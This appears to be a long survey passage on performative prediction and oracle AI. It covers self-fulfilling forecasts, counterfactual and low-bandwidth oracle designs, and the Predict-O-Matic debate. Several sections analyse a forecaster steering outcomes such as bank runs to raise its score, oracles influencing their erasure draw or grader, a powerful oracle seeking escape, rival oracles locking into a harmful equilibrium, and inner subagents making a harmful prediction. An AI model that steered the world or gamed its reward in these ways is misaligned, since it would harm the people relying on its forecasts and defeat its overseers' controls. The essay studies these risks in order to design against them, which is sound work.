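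Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction function makes the only honest answer suboptimal. They first imagine a world where every announced probability turns out to be exactly right. The forecaster can then score better by moving from a middling probability to a more extreme one, because *G* is strictly convex. Now suppose the true probability shifts very slightly from the announced one towards the middling one. The middling probability becomes the only fixed point, and so the only honest answer. But the scores change only slightly, so the extreme announcement still earns a higher score.

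They also show that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability one no announcement strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal. An honest optimum requires one of the two exceptions above, either a reaction that is flat at exactly the right point or a fixed point exactly where *G* is flat, and a random draw almost never produces either.

The result doesn't cover forecasts that have no influence, such as the forecast of tomorrow's rain. A forecaster that is "almost never honest" can still be close to right. The wheat forecaster, for example, misses by less than four percentage points.

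### How large the errors get

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event, the announcement can be wrong by at most half the maximum slope of *f* under the quadratic rule, and by at most about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic rule. If changing the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true probability by more than a tenth of a point, the error is at most about 5 points under the quadratic rule and 2 points under the logarithmic rule.

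Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how often errors approach these limits. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the location of the fixed point. The worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a forecaster can maximise its score by announcing certainty when the true chance is only 75%.

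Above a slope of 0.5, the errors get smaller again. The best announcement under the quadratic rule is then always 0 or 1, and readers follow it so closely that it nearly comes true. With a slope of 0.9, the error is never more than 5 points. This is not very reassuring, because the error is small when the forecaster has the most control over the outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a bank run rises with the announced probability at a slope of 0.97 until it reaches the function's only fixed point at 0.8, and is flat after that. The only honest announcement is therefore 80%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. But if the forecaster announces 0, the true chance falls to 2.4% and the expected score rises to 0.952. Somebody checking its record would find an error of only 2.4 points, even though announcing 0 instead of 80% had lowered the chance of a run by almost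 78 points.

For events with more possible outcomes, the simulations used 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes each. The researchers abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes and analysed the other 948. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities, treated as points in space. The average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. Wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about 0.1.

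These are toy models, and nobody knows whether real readers react like randomly generated matrices. But they suggest that the error depends on more than how strongly readers react. In the five-outcome simulations, the error was more closely correlated with how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31).

### Can a better scoring rule solve this?

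With two outcomes, the error depends on the slope of *G* divided by its curvature, so developers can make it small by choosing a *G* whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential function *e* raised to the power *Kp*, whose curvature is always *K* times its slope. The error is then at most the slope of *f* divided by *K*, so if developers know how strongly readers can react, they can choose a *K* that keeps the error below any limit they want.

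This rule penalises misstatements very unevenly. Suppose the maximum slope of *f* is 1 and the developers want errors below one percentage point, which requires a *K* of 100. The penalty for a small misstatement is then about 17 million times larger near a probability of 2/3 than near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI system trained with this rule may learn to predict much less accurately near 1/2, where mistakes barely affect its score. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

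The exponential rule doesn't protect the bank either. Its honest score rises with the probability of the event, so among the three fixed points the forecaster would pick 90%. The developers could reverse this by defining the event as "no run", in which case the forecaster would pick a 10% chance of a run. That might be sensible, but the developers would then be choosing the outcome through the wording of the question. Heitzig worries about the oracle having this kind of discretion.

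With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the bank might survive, merge or fail. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, and *G* gives the height of a landscape above it. Each contour line connects forecasts that would score equally well if they were correct. Where a contour bends gently, the forecaster loses little score by misreporting along it. For any rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function in which moving the forecast sideways along such a contour pushes the true probabilities uphill, towards a more predictable outcome. The developers could prevent this only by making every contour bend sharply. The triangle is too big for that, because a contour drawn around a circle in the middle must bend gently where it touches the circle.

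With two outcomes there is only a line to move along, so the problem doesn't arise.

It is less clear how much this impossibility result matters in practice. When readers react weakly, the proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 times the slope of *f* is unavoidable in the worst case. No rule can be perfect, but one could be good enough. Such a rule would still not determine the choice between fixed points.

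### Optimal predictions and stable predictions

So far the forecaster has chosen its announcement by considering how readers will react. Machine learning researchers distinguish this from another way to score well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers models whose predictions guide decisions about many people. A bank might predict that a loan applicant is likely to default and charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

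A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss once its own effect on the data is counted. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from deploying it, with those data held fixed.

For a single probability and a strictly proper score, the stable announcements are exactly the fixed points, so all three honest answers about the bank are stable. The optimal announcement of 100% is unstable because it leads to a 94.6% chance of a run, and given that chance, a forecast of 94.6% would have been better.

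Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To put numbers in their formulas, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. This is the same exaggeration as in the bank example, but with only one stable forecast.

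An optimal forecaster moves first and plans for the readers' response, whereas a stable forecast results if the forecaster and the readers each respond to the other without trying to lead. Oesterheld and colleagues formalise both as games and show that the stable predictions are the equilibria of the game in which both sides move simultaneously.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe the difference as one between learning and steering. A new model can do better than an old one by fitting the existing data more closely, which is learning, or by changing the data to something easier to fit, which is steering. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing a 90% chance of a run and switches to 100%. The total change in its expected quadratic score splits into two parts:

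- Learning: if the true chance stayed at 90%, the score would fall from 0.82 to 0.80.
- Steering: because the true chance rises to 94.6%, the score then goes up from 0.80 to 0.892.

The new forecast is worse at describing the old world and more than makes up for it by changing the world.

Whether steering is a fault depends on what people want from the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. Using these methods makes sense if the loss measures something worth reducing, such as illness among patients. But if it measures only forecasting error, they would lead to the newspaper announcing that a bank run is certain. Stability is the better standard for an oracle, because a stable oracle's answers are at least true.

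The data never contradict a stable prediction, which is a weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. If the newspaper always announces 90% for banks like this one, about 90% of them suffer runs, and if it always announces 10%, about 10% do. Its record looks excellent in both cases, and neither record shows that the other rate was possible.

### What repeated retraining does to the bank

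Developers often retrain their models when the data change. In the simplest version, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, they deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to those data, and repeat. In the bank example, suppose there are many similar banks, so that the developers can see how often runs follow a given announcement. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the next announcement is then the true probability of a run given the last announcement, so *p* becomes *f(p)*.

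If the developers begin with an announcement of 50%, retraining lowers it to 47.6% and then 44.6%. After ten rounds it has fallen to about 11.6%, and it continues towards 10%. If they begin with 70%, the announcement rises to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and is about 88% after ten rounds, approaching 90%. Even if they begin with the performatively optimal announcement of 100%, retraining lowers it to 94.6%, then 92.6%, and it approaches 90%.

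The slope of *f* at each fixed point explains the pattern, because each round multiplies a small gap between the announcement and the fixed point by roughly this slope. The slope is 0.40 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so gaps shrink. At 60% it is 1.225, so gaps grow, and the announcements move away unless they start at exactly 60%. By definition 60% is performatively stable, but the term is misleading here because retraining won't keep a nearby forecast there.

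Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many parameters. Let *ε* be the greatest rate at which the data can change as the model changes, *γ* the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* the greatest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes with the data. If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For a single probability and squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1, so the slope of *f* must stay strictly between −1 and 1. The wheat forecast meets this condition with a slope of −0.5, which is why each of Morgenstern's endless corrections was half the size of the one before.

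The bank's reaction function doesn't meet the condition, because its slope reaches about 1.245. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. It can still converge, and in the bank example it always does, but where it ends up depends on where it starts.

In other cases retraining does fail to converge. If readers always do the opposite of what the forecast suggests, so that *f(p)* = 1 − *p*, an announcement of 70% leads to 30%, which leads back to 70%, and so on indefinitely. The correct answer, 50%, is halfway between them, and the developers could find it immediately by training on data from both rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge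 for a broader class of problems.

### Other ways to reach a stable point

Repeated risk minimisation works because it treats the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures have the same property, including repeated gradient descent, which moves the forecast a small step towards the observed outcomes instead of matching them fully. It approaches a nearby fixed point if outcomes there react weakly enough to the forecast.

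Another approach is no-regret learning. A learner's regret is how much better the best alternative forecasts would have scored on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the newspaper keeps announcing 100%, runs happen 94.6% of the time, and a rival who privately predicted 94.6% would have scored about 0.006 higher per bank in expectation. The newspaper's total regret therefore keeps growing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average forecasting error does.

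This depends on how the developers define regret. If they instead compare the newspaper's score with what the rival would have scored by publishing its own forecasts, the rival's score includes the effect of those forecasts on readers, and a no-regret learner has to find the performatively optimal announcement. Two systems could therefore both be called "no-regret" and give opposite advice about the bank.

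Prediction markets can also lead to fixed points. In the model Oesterheld and colleagues use, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' predictions, and each trader receives a proper score. A trader with little weight can hardly affect the outcome, so they have little incentive to misreport. In the bank example under the quadratic rule, a trader with 1% of the weight would misreport by at most about 0.6 percentage points at equilibrium. The market's forecast is close to a fixed point if all traders are small, but a large trader could still distort it.

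Some reaction functions have no fixed point, so none of these procedures could find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the forecaster choose its announcements at random. With the wheat growers whose reaction jumps at 50%, a forecaster that alternated at random between 49.9% and 50% would see a glut about half the time, because the true probability would be 0.8 after one announcement and 0.2 after the other. Only a test that distinguished between these two nearly identical announcements could show that the forecasts were wrong.

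Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find a randomised forecaster that passes a chosen set of such tests, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in how people react, and without knowing in advance how they will react. Results from the 1950s showed only that a correct forecast exists. The algorithm removes much of the practical obstacle for forecasts that developers make repeatedly, such as forecasts of loan applicants' default risk. But it learns from many cases in which people react in the same way, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so it offers little help with a single bank.

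Perdomo also proves that, in general, a forecast can pass every accuracy test and still have the highest forecasting loss of all the available alternatives. Suppose that whatever probability a forecaster announces for an event becomes its true probability. A forecaster who always announces 50% is then perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but 50% is the least informative forecast possible. Any other announcement would also have been correct and would have scored better.

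For the bank, then, stability guarantees that the forecast is accurate but doesn't determine which accurate forecast the system gives. A first forecast of 59% eventually leads to a 10% chance of a run, and a first forecast of 61% leads to 90%. The developers might have taken that first forecast from last year's data or from a rough guess. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this is still safer than letting the forecaster optimise the choice, because the procedure doesn't search for the more predictable world. They may be right, but depositors could still face a 90% chance of a run, and anyone who can set the first forecast can choose which outcome is likely. They suggest using such a system only for questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. To identify those questions, the developers would need to know a good deal about how readers react to forecasts.

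## The counterfactual oracle, rewarded only for answers nobody reads

If readers' reactions give an oracle a reason to distort its forecasts, developers could reward it only for forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a counterfactual oracle. A random draw decides whether people see each forecast. The oracle doesn't know the result when it makes the forecast, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

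### How the design works

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a simpler design that is safe but useless. Developers could shut the oracle down after every answer, before anyone reads it. Readers' reactions could then never affect its reward, but neither could the accuracy of the answer, so the oracle would have no reason to be right. They therefore add a secret check on a small random share of the answers. A single run has five steps:

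1. The developers ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, which means hiding it from everyone while an automated system keeps a copy.
4. If the draw doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
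5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule *S*.

Let *E* be the event that the draw erases the answer, and let *I*_E be 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*).

The oracle's answer affects its expected reward only in runs where the answer is erased, so the best answer is E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Because an unread answer can't influence anyone, what the oracle says can't change this expected value. This restores the condition under which proper scoring rules give honest answers the highest expected reward.

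In the earlier bankruptcy example, the firm fails with probability 0.3 if people hear nothing, 0.9 if they read "it will fail" and 0.2 if they read "it will survive". Suppose the draw erases 1% of answers. "Survive" has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, and "fail" has 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the oracle says "survive". A different erasure rate would scale both rewards equally, so the best answer would stay the same. Among a hundred firms whose forecasts people read, answering "survive" avoids the seventy extra failures that an ordinary accuracy reward would cause.

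The reward in read runs has to be constant, because even a small reward for accuracy there can change which answer is best. Suppose the oracle also received a fraction of the normal reward whenever a published answer came true. "Fail" is right 10 percentage points more often than "survive" when people read it and 40 points less often when nobody does, but read runs are 99 times as common, so "fail" would become the better answer once the fraction passed about 4%. Developers could create such a reward by accident, for instance by comparing several versions of the oracle and keeping the one whose published answers were most often right.

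### Cutting one arrow at a time

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to check the design. They describe the random draw as a biased coin toss that puts the system into one of two modes, and they make a diagram for each mode.

| | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answer | The users | Only the grading machine |
| Reward | Always 0 | 1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong |
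| Arrows removed from the original diagram | All arrows into the reward | answer → world state |

In read mode, the answer can still bankrupt the firm, but the bankruptcy doesn't affect the oracle's reward. The reward depends on whether the firm survives only in reward mode, where the answer cannot affect the firm because nobody reads it. The reward-mode diagram is the same as the one for supervised learning. Neither diagram contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the firm's survival in either mode.

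A single diagram that included the coin would be misleading. It would need an arrow from the answer to the world state, for the runs in which people read the answer, and another from the world state to the reward, for the runs in which the machine grades the answer. Together these arrows form the dangerous path, so the graphical criterion would indicate a possible incentive. There is no incentive, because the two arrows never operate in the same run.

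Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent the idea with a twin network, a causal graph that contains two versions of the world. People read the answer in the actual version but not in the counterfactual one. Both versions share background conditions, such as the firm's debts. The reward depends only on the counterfactual version, so any effect the answer has on the actual firm doesn't change the reward.

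The twin network defines a reward for every answer based on what would happen if nobody read it. When people do read the answer, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The coin toss avoids this problem by giving a reward only in runs where nobody reads the answer.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to 0. If people see it, the profit becomes 60% of the prediction plus 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the network publicly predicts 6.

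The network learned only from erased runs. Its error fell to zero in those runs but not in read runs, because it kept predicting what each company would earn without publicity. The formula implies that a fully trained network's public predictions are too low by 30% of the predicted profit. The prediction that would stay correct after publication is 1.75 times the unread profit, or 10.5 for the company that would have made 6.

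The result confirms the arithmetic of the design but is little evidence of how a more capable system would behave. The network's only input was the company's identity, and it learned from fixed profits, so it had no opportunity to manipulate anyone. The experiment is more useful for showing what the design gives up, since with reactions this strong, even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle can give every reader a badly wrong forecast.

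### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle whose developers never have to withhold a real answer. The oracle learns a model of the world from observation, then makes a modified copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen instead of an answer. It finds the answer that would be the best prediction in this modified world and displays it in the real one. If the model correctly predicts a 30% chance that the firm will fail after a blank screen, the oracle shows its real users the answer that the firm will survive.

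It is hard to learn what happens after a blank screen if real users never see one. Holtman points out that the random erasures in the original design solve this problem, and describes them as a kind of exploration, in which a system tries an unusual action to learn its effects. He also suggests learning from occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question. For a question about an airline, a wheat forecast is as good as a blank screen because it doesn't affect what investors think of the airline. A fuel price forecast would affect their view, so it wouldn't work.

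A mistake in the model could do as much damage as a bad incentive. Suppose most of the system's records come from firms that it had publicly predicted would fail, and 90% of those firms did. If the model attributes these failures to the firms' finances and doesn't account for the effect of the forecasts, it will also predict a 90% failure rate when a blank screen replaces the forecast. The oracle will then answer "fail" for the next firm, even with no incentive to influence investors, and they will react as they did before. Holtman's design avoids the need to erase real answers, but it depends on the model's estimate of a situation that may never have occurred.

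### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses its answer from a list the developers have checked in advance. The design is meant to stop an oracle from talking its users into releasing it. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and either word seems unlikely to persuade anybody. For more open questions, the developers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

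People always read this oracle's answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, so its answers can still affect its reward by changing the world. A short list doesn't protect the firm in the bankruptcy example, since the harmful answer is a single word.

The designers' remedy is to restrict the questions. They call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing answers does not change which answer is best. To state this exactly, they include a blank answer ∅ in the list *L*. If *R(o′)* is the reward for answer *o′*, the condition is

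argmax E(*R(o′)* | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R(o′)*),

where "argmax" means the answer in *L* with the highest expected reward. The left side grades each possible answer in a world where the oracle has said nothing, and the right side grades each answer in the world that results from announcing it. When the two sides agree, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

The bankruptcy question fails this test with the original numbers but passes if investors react less strongly to bad news:

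| Situation | Chance that "survive" is right | Chance that "fail" is right |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle says nothing | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The oracle announces the answer, and "fail" raises the chance of failure to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The oracle announces the answer, and "fail" raises the chance of failure only to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the last row, announcing "fail" would double the firm's chance of failure, but "survive" is still the better answer. So the condition allows answers to have large effects, as long as those effects don't change which answer is best.

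Questions whose outcomes don't depend on publicity, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or which of several published proofs contains an error, always meet the condition. Questions about markets might not. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the developers ask which share will do best next week. Under the reward rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for naming the worst, and evenly spaced amounts for those in between.

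An oracle might be asked which share will rise the most. If nobody heard its forecast, one share would rise by 8%, another by 5%, and the rest by less. If being named adds two percentage points to a share's rise, the second share would rise by only 7%, so the oracle can earn the full reward only by naming the first. But if being named adds four points, the second share would rise by 9%, so naming either share earns the full reward. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

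Some answers can be graded only by comparison with an alternative. Suppose a foundation asks which research project to fund. If it funds only the project the oracle names, it cannot tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. Funding then favours neither project, but the oracle's endorsement could still help the one it chose, for example by attracting better staff. The foundation could reduce this effect by keeping the oracle's choice secret.

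Combining short answers can also be dangerous. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They need ten bits, so they might ask two oracles for five each. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can grade only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it were rewarded for their combined results, so the developers have to settle each reward before asking the next question.

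Developers can tell whether a question meets the condition only if they know what would happen without an announcement and how people would react to each possible announcement. If they knew this about the bankruptcy, they would have little need for the oracle. The counterfactual design has the considerable advantage of not requiring this knowledge.

### A forecast for a world without the forecast

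Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The answer is conditional on nobody reading it, and the person asking knew from the start that reading it would make that condition false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer is about a situation they are not in.

How serious this is depends on what the reader wants to do. In the wheat example, a counterfactual oracle would announce a 70% chance of a glut, which is the chance if growers hear no forecast. Once the growers read the forecast, their reaction would reduce the chance to 55%. A ministry deciding whether to warn the growers needs the 70% figure, because it wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. A merchant deciding how much storage to rent after the growers have read the forecast needs the 55% figure.

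The counterfactual design works well for warnings. An ordinary accuracy reward penalises a warning that prevents the disaster, like the asteroid forecast in the first section, but a counterfactual oracle gets zero reward for any published warning, whether or not the asteroid hits. Its reward therefore doesn't fall when people act on the warning.

Even then, readers have to interpret the answer carefully, because people still act in the scenario where nobody reads it. If astronomers would have found and diverted the asteroid without the oracle's help, the correct counterfactual answer is that an impact is unlikely, but those astronomers would be wrong to stop looking after reading it.

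Some questions make no sense for a counterfactual oracle. Suppose a company asks how many shareholders will sell after reading the oracle's answer. Nobody reads the answer in the erased runs, so the best answer is always zero. Heitzig says a counterfactual design has to exclude such self-referential questions.

Readers can sometimes correct a counterfactual forecast themselves. A merchant who knows how the growers will react can work out that a forecast of 70% means the true chance is now 55%, but estimating that reaction is often the hardest part of the forecast. A stronger defense of the design is that a counterfactual question has only one correct answer. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and as the startup and bank-run examples showed, that question can have several correct answers with very different consequences. A counterfactual oracle never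 has to choose between them. This makes it the better tool for deciding whether to intervene, though it is poorly suited to planning around a forecast that everybody has already read.

Heitzig directs the objection partly at *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a predictor with no goals of its own. He groups it with designs that ask only counterfactual questions. In the simplest version he describes, the question assumes that the answer is deleted or has no effect. But Fornasiere and colleagues ask how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer *q*, for different values of *q*. In the example of the firm, the chance of failure is 90% if the system answers "fail" and 20% if it answers "survive". One of these figures describes the world in which people have read the published answer, so the wrong-world objection applies to Armstrong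 and O'Rourke's design but not to this one. Heitzig's other concern, about how to choose when several answers would be correct, still applies.

### What the erased answers cost

When an answer is erased, the person who wanted it doesn't get it. The answer also has to concern something that will happen, so that there is an outcome to grade it against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer.

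If few answers are erased, users lose little but the system learns slowly. If the draw erases 1% of answers, a type of question that comes up five times a year will produce one graded answer every twenty years on average. Erasing half the answers would produce one about every five months, but users would lose half of what they asked for. Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the problem by putting many questions into a single run and adding up the scores if the run is erased. The developers can also start a new run as soon as an unerased one ends, without waiting for the outcome, but neither measure creates more examples of a rare event.

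High-stakes questions are the most difficult to handle. Developers would be tempted to exempt an asteroid warning from erasure, because even a 1% erasure rate means a 1% chance of losing a correct warning. But if they always exempt such questions, the reward for answering them is always zero, and the oracle has no incentive to get them right. They might hope that an oracle trained on low-stakes questions will answer high-stakes ones in the same way. It may well do so, but that depends on the disposition that training produces, since the reward scheme gives no incentive for it.

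### Keeping the oracle away from the draw

The design also fails if the oracle can tell in advance whether people will read its answer. Suppose the developers erase answers only at weekends, and the oracle knows what day it is. On a weekday, every answer earns zero, whether it is accurate, careless or harmful, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers or to inform them.

If the oracle can influence the draw, it may have an incentive to do so. Under the rule used by Everitt and colleagues, an oracle that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in reward mode and zero in read mode, so it would gain by getting more of its answers erased. The quadratic score creates the opposite incentive. Its highest possible value is zero, and an honest forecast of a 30% chance of failure has an expected score of −0.21. Since read mode gives zero, the oracle would gain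 by getting more of its answers read. Developers could set the reward in read mode to match the expected score, but that score differs from question to question. Using a source of randomness that the oracle cannot influence is easier.

Leaks are another risk, because an employee might see an erased answer and tell investors. In the bankruptcy example, if a fraction *d* of erased answers becomes public, "survive" is right with probability 0.7 + 0.1*d* and "fail" with probability 0.3 + 0.6*d*, so "fail" is the better answer only if more than 80% of erased answers leak. By contrast, rewarding published answers at about 4% of the normal rate was enough to reverse the oracle's choice. For ordinary forecasting, developers should therefore worry more about accidentally rewarding published answers than about an occasional leak.

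This reassurance doesn't extend to the very powerful oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind, which would get the highest possible reward if it escaped. Even a small chance that someone reads an erased answer might then be worth exploiting. The automated grader also reads the answer before the reward is decided, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate it. This assumption is easier to believe if the grader compares two numbers than if it evaluates a long report, so limiting the length of answers could help in the counterfactual design too.

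### When another oracle answers the same question

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a different oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate it. Suppose people always turn to a second oracle, which predicts that the firm will fail. The firm then fails with probability 0.9, even though nobody has read the first oracle's answer. The first oracle's best answer is now "fail" as well. It cannot influence the outcome in the runs where it is rewarded, but its answer no longer predicts what would happen without a forecast.

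The first oracle reports E(*F* | *E*₁), the expected outcome given that its own answer is erased, but the developers want E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected outcome if the second oracle's answer is erased too. Holtman's design has the same weakness, because the people in the model might respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

Two counterfactual oracles can sustain a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two rival companies each run an oracle to predict whether firms will survive, each independently erases 1% of its oracle's answers, and investors react to whatever they can read. When one oracle's answer is erased, the other's is nearly always public and still affects what happens. If both oracles answer "survive", they are right in 79.9% of the runs that count towards their rewards. If both answer "fail", they are right in 89.4%. Either oracle would do much worse if it alone switched,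 so both patterns are stable, and the one that bankrupts firms scores higher.

The companies could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that they erase their answers about a given firm together. Investors would then see neither oracle's answer in any graded run, and "survive" would again be right 70% of the time and "fail" 30%. But competing companies would have to agree to withhold the same forecasts at the same time, and any company that stayed out could sell its forecast to investors who had no other forecast.

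## Whether training for accuracy produces a predictor that steers

In the bankruptcy example, an oracle that maximises its reward answers "fail", because that answer is right 90% of the time and "survive" only 80%. But developers adjust a neural network until its answers match the outcomes, without building in a goal of maximising reward, so the finished network may or may not steer, that is, choose answers for their effects.

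AI safety researchers argued about this at length in 2019, after Abram Demski, one of their number, published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. John Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that a machine like Predict-O-Matic would not steer by default, and offered the prize for a clear explanation of what could go wrong. Demski and several others answered in the comments.

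### Three arguments in a story

The Predict-O-Matic answers questions in ordinary language and learns by reducing its prediction errors. An engineer in the story explains that the machine doesn't distinguish its answer from the observation it predicts. Asked how likely an event is if the machine predicts it, the machine computes the probability of the event given the event, which is 1. A mathematician explains that a learning algorithm might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy and could go in circles or wander at random. Later the machine deliberately shapes people's personalities, even when this makes its predictions worse in the short run.

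The arguments in this story vary widely in strength. The strongest is that a machine can become more accurate by changing the world, as the bank-run forecaster does when it announces that a run is certain. This is a claim about incentive, and the earlier calculations establish it.

The story also suggests that a learner can drift into self-fulfilling answers without searching for them. In the comments, Demski imagines someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do next and often follows the answer, which makes their behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The person and the machine reach a fixed point without either searching for one.

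The most speculative argument is that parts of the machine could develop aims of their own. They would be like traders in a prediction market, who profit from knowing something the others don't. A trader can gain such knowledge by causing a surprise, for instance by betting on the date of a murder and then committing it. Similarly, if parts of a learned system competed for influence over its answers, a part could gain influence by causing events that only it had foreseen. This would make the world less predictable to everyone else, whereas a forecaster that maximises its own accuracy would make it more predictable.

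The researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a related danger in a predictor that weighs many hypotheses about the world. One hypothesis might amount to an intelligent agent that predicts correctly until it has enough weight to make a single harmful prediction with irreversible effects. Both versions of the danger assume a lot about what goes on inside a trained network, but the case for taking self-fulfilling answers seriously doesn't depend on either.

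### Does the predictor have to recognise itself?

Maxwell called present learning algorithms dualists, after the view that mind and world are separate. If the training data include facts about the machine, the algorithm looks for patterns in them as in any other data. The finished predictor may have learned that people consult something called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in particular leads it to connect that machine's next answer with the one it is computing. Maxwell thought making the connection would probably require special code.

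He also argued that a predictor cannot use its answer as evidence while it is still calculating it. He compared the predictor to an analyst who writes a column predicting that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing it, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and searches for one that would still be true after publication. A predictor without this extra search step publishes its first forecast, which may be wrong.

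Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, expected training to make the connection without any special code, because training favours simple models. A predictor that has to model itself would store the same information twice, once in the part that makes its predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler network would use one copy for both. Maxwell replied that a network doesn't automatically contain knowledge of its own workings, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. Hubinger answered that people have very good models of themselves, and that a network would need a model only of how it predicts, not of its weights.

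They didn't settle this, but a predictor can reach self-fulfilling answers without recognising itself, so the question matters less than it seems. Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example involves a predictor that believes the metal box on its owner's desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. This depends on how carefully they look after the records, which depends on the box's answer. The less secure the records are, the more the owner will spend on paper, and the more paperclips they will need. The predictor therefore expects the box to announce the lowest probability that would come true once announced. Because announcing this number would make it correct, the predictor gives it as its answer, without realising that the predictor itself is the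 box.

Nothing explains why the predictor would come to believe this about the box, but once it does, its own answers confirm the belief. It could equally have believed that the box chooses prophecies that turn out well, and its answers would have confirmed that too.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, starts from the much more ordinary belief that some forecasting system's predictions always seem to come true. Suppose the predictor keeps revising its picture of the future until the parts are consistent. In the bank example, it might first assume that the newspaper's system will announce a 50% chance of a run, then calculate that the true chance would be 47.6%. This contradicts the belief that the system is always right, so the predictor changes the assumed announcement to 47.6% and checks again, repeating the process until it reaches 10%.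 These are the same steps as in repeated retraining, except that the predictor takes them all before giving any answer.

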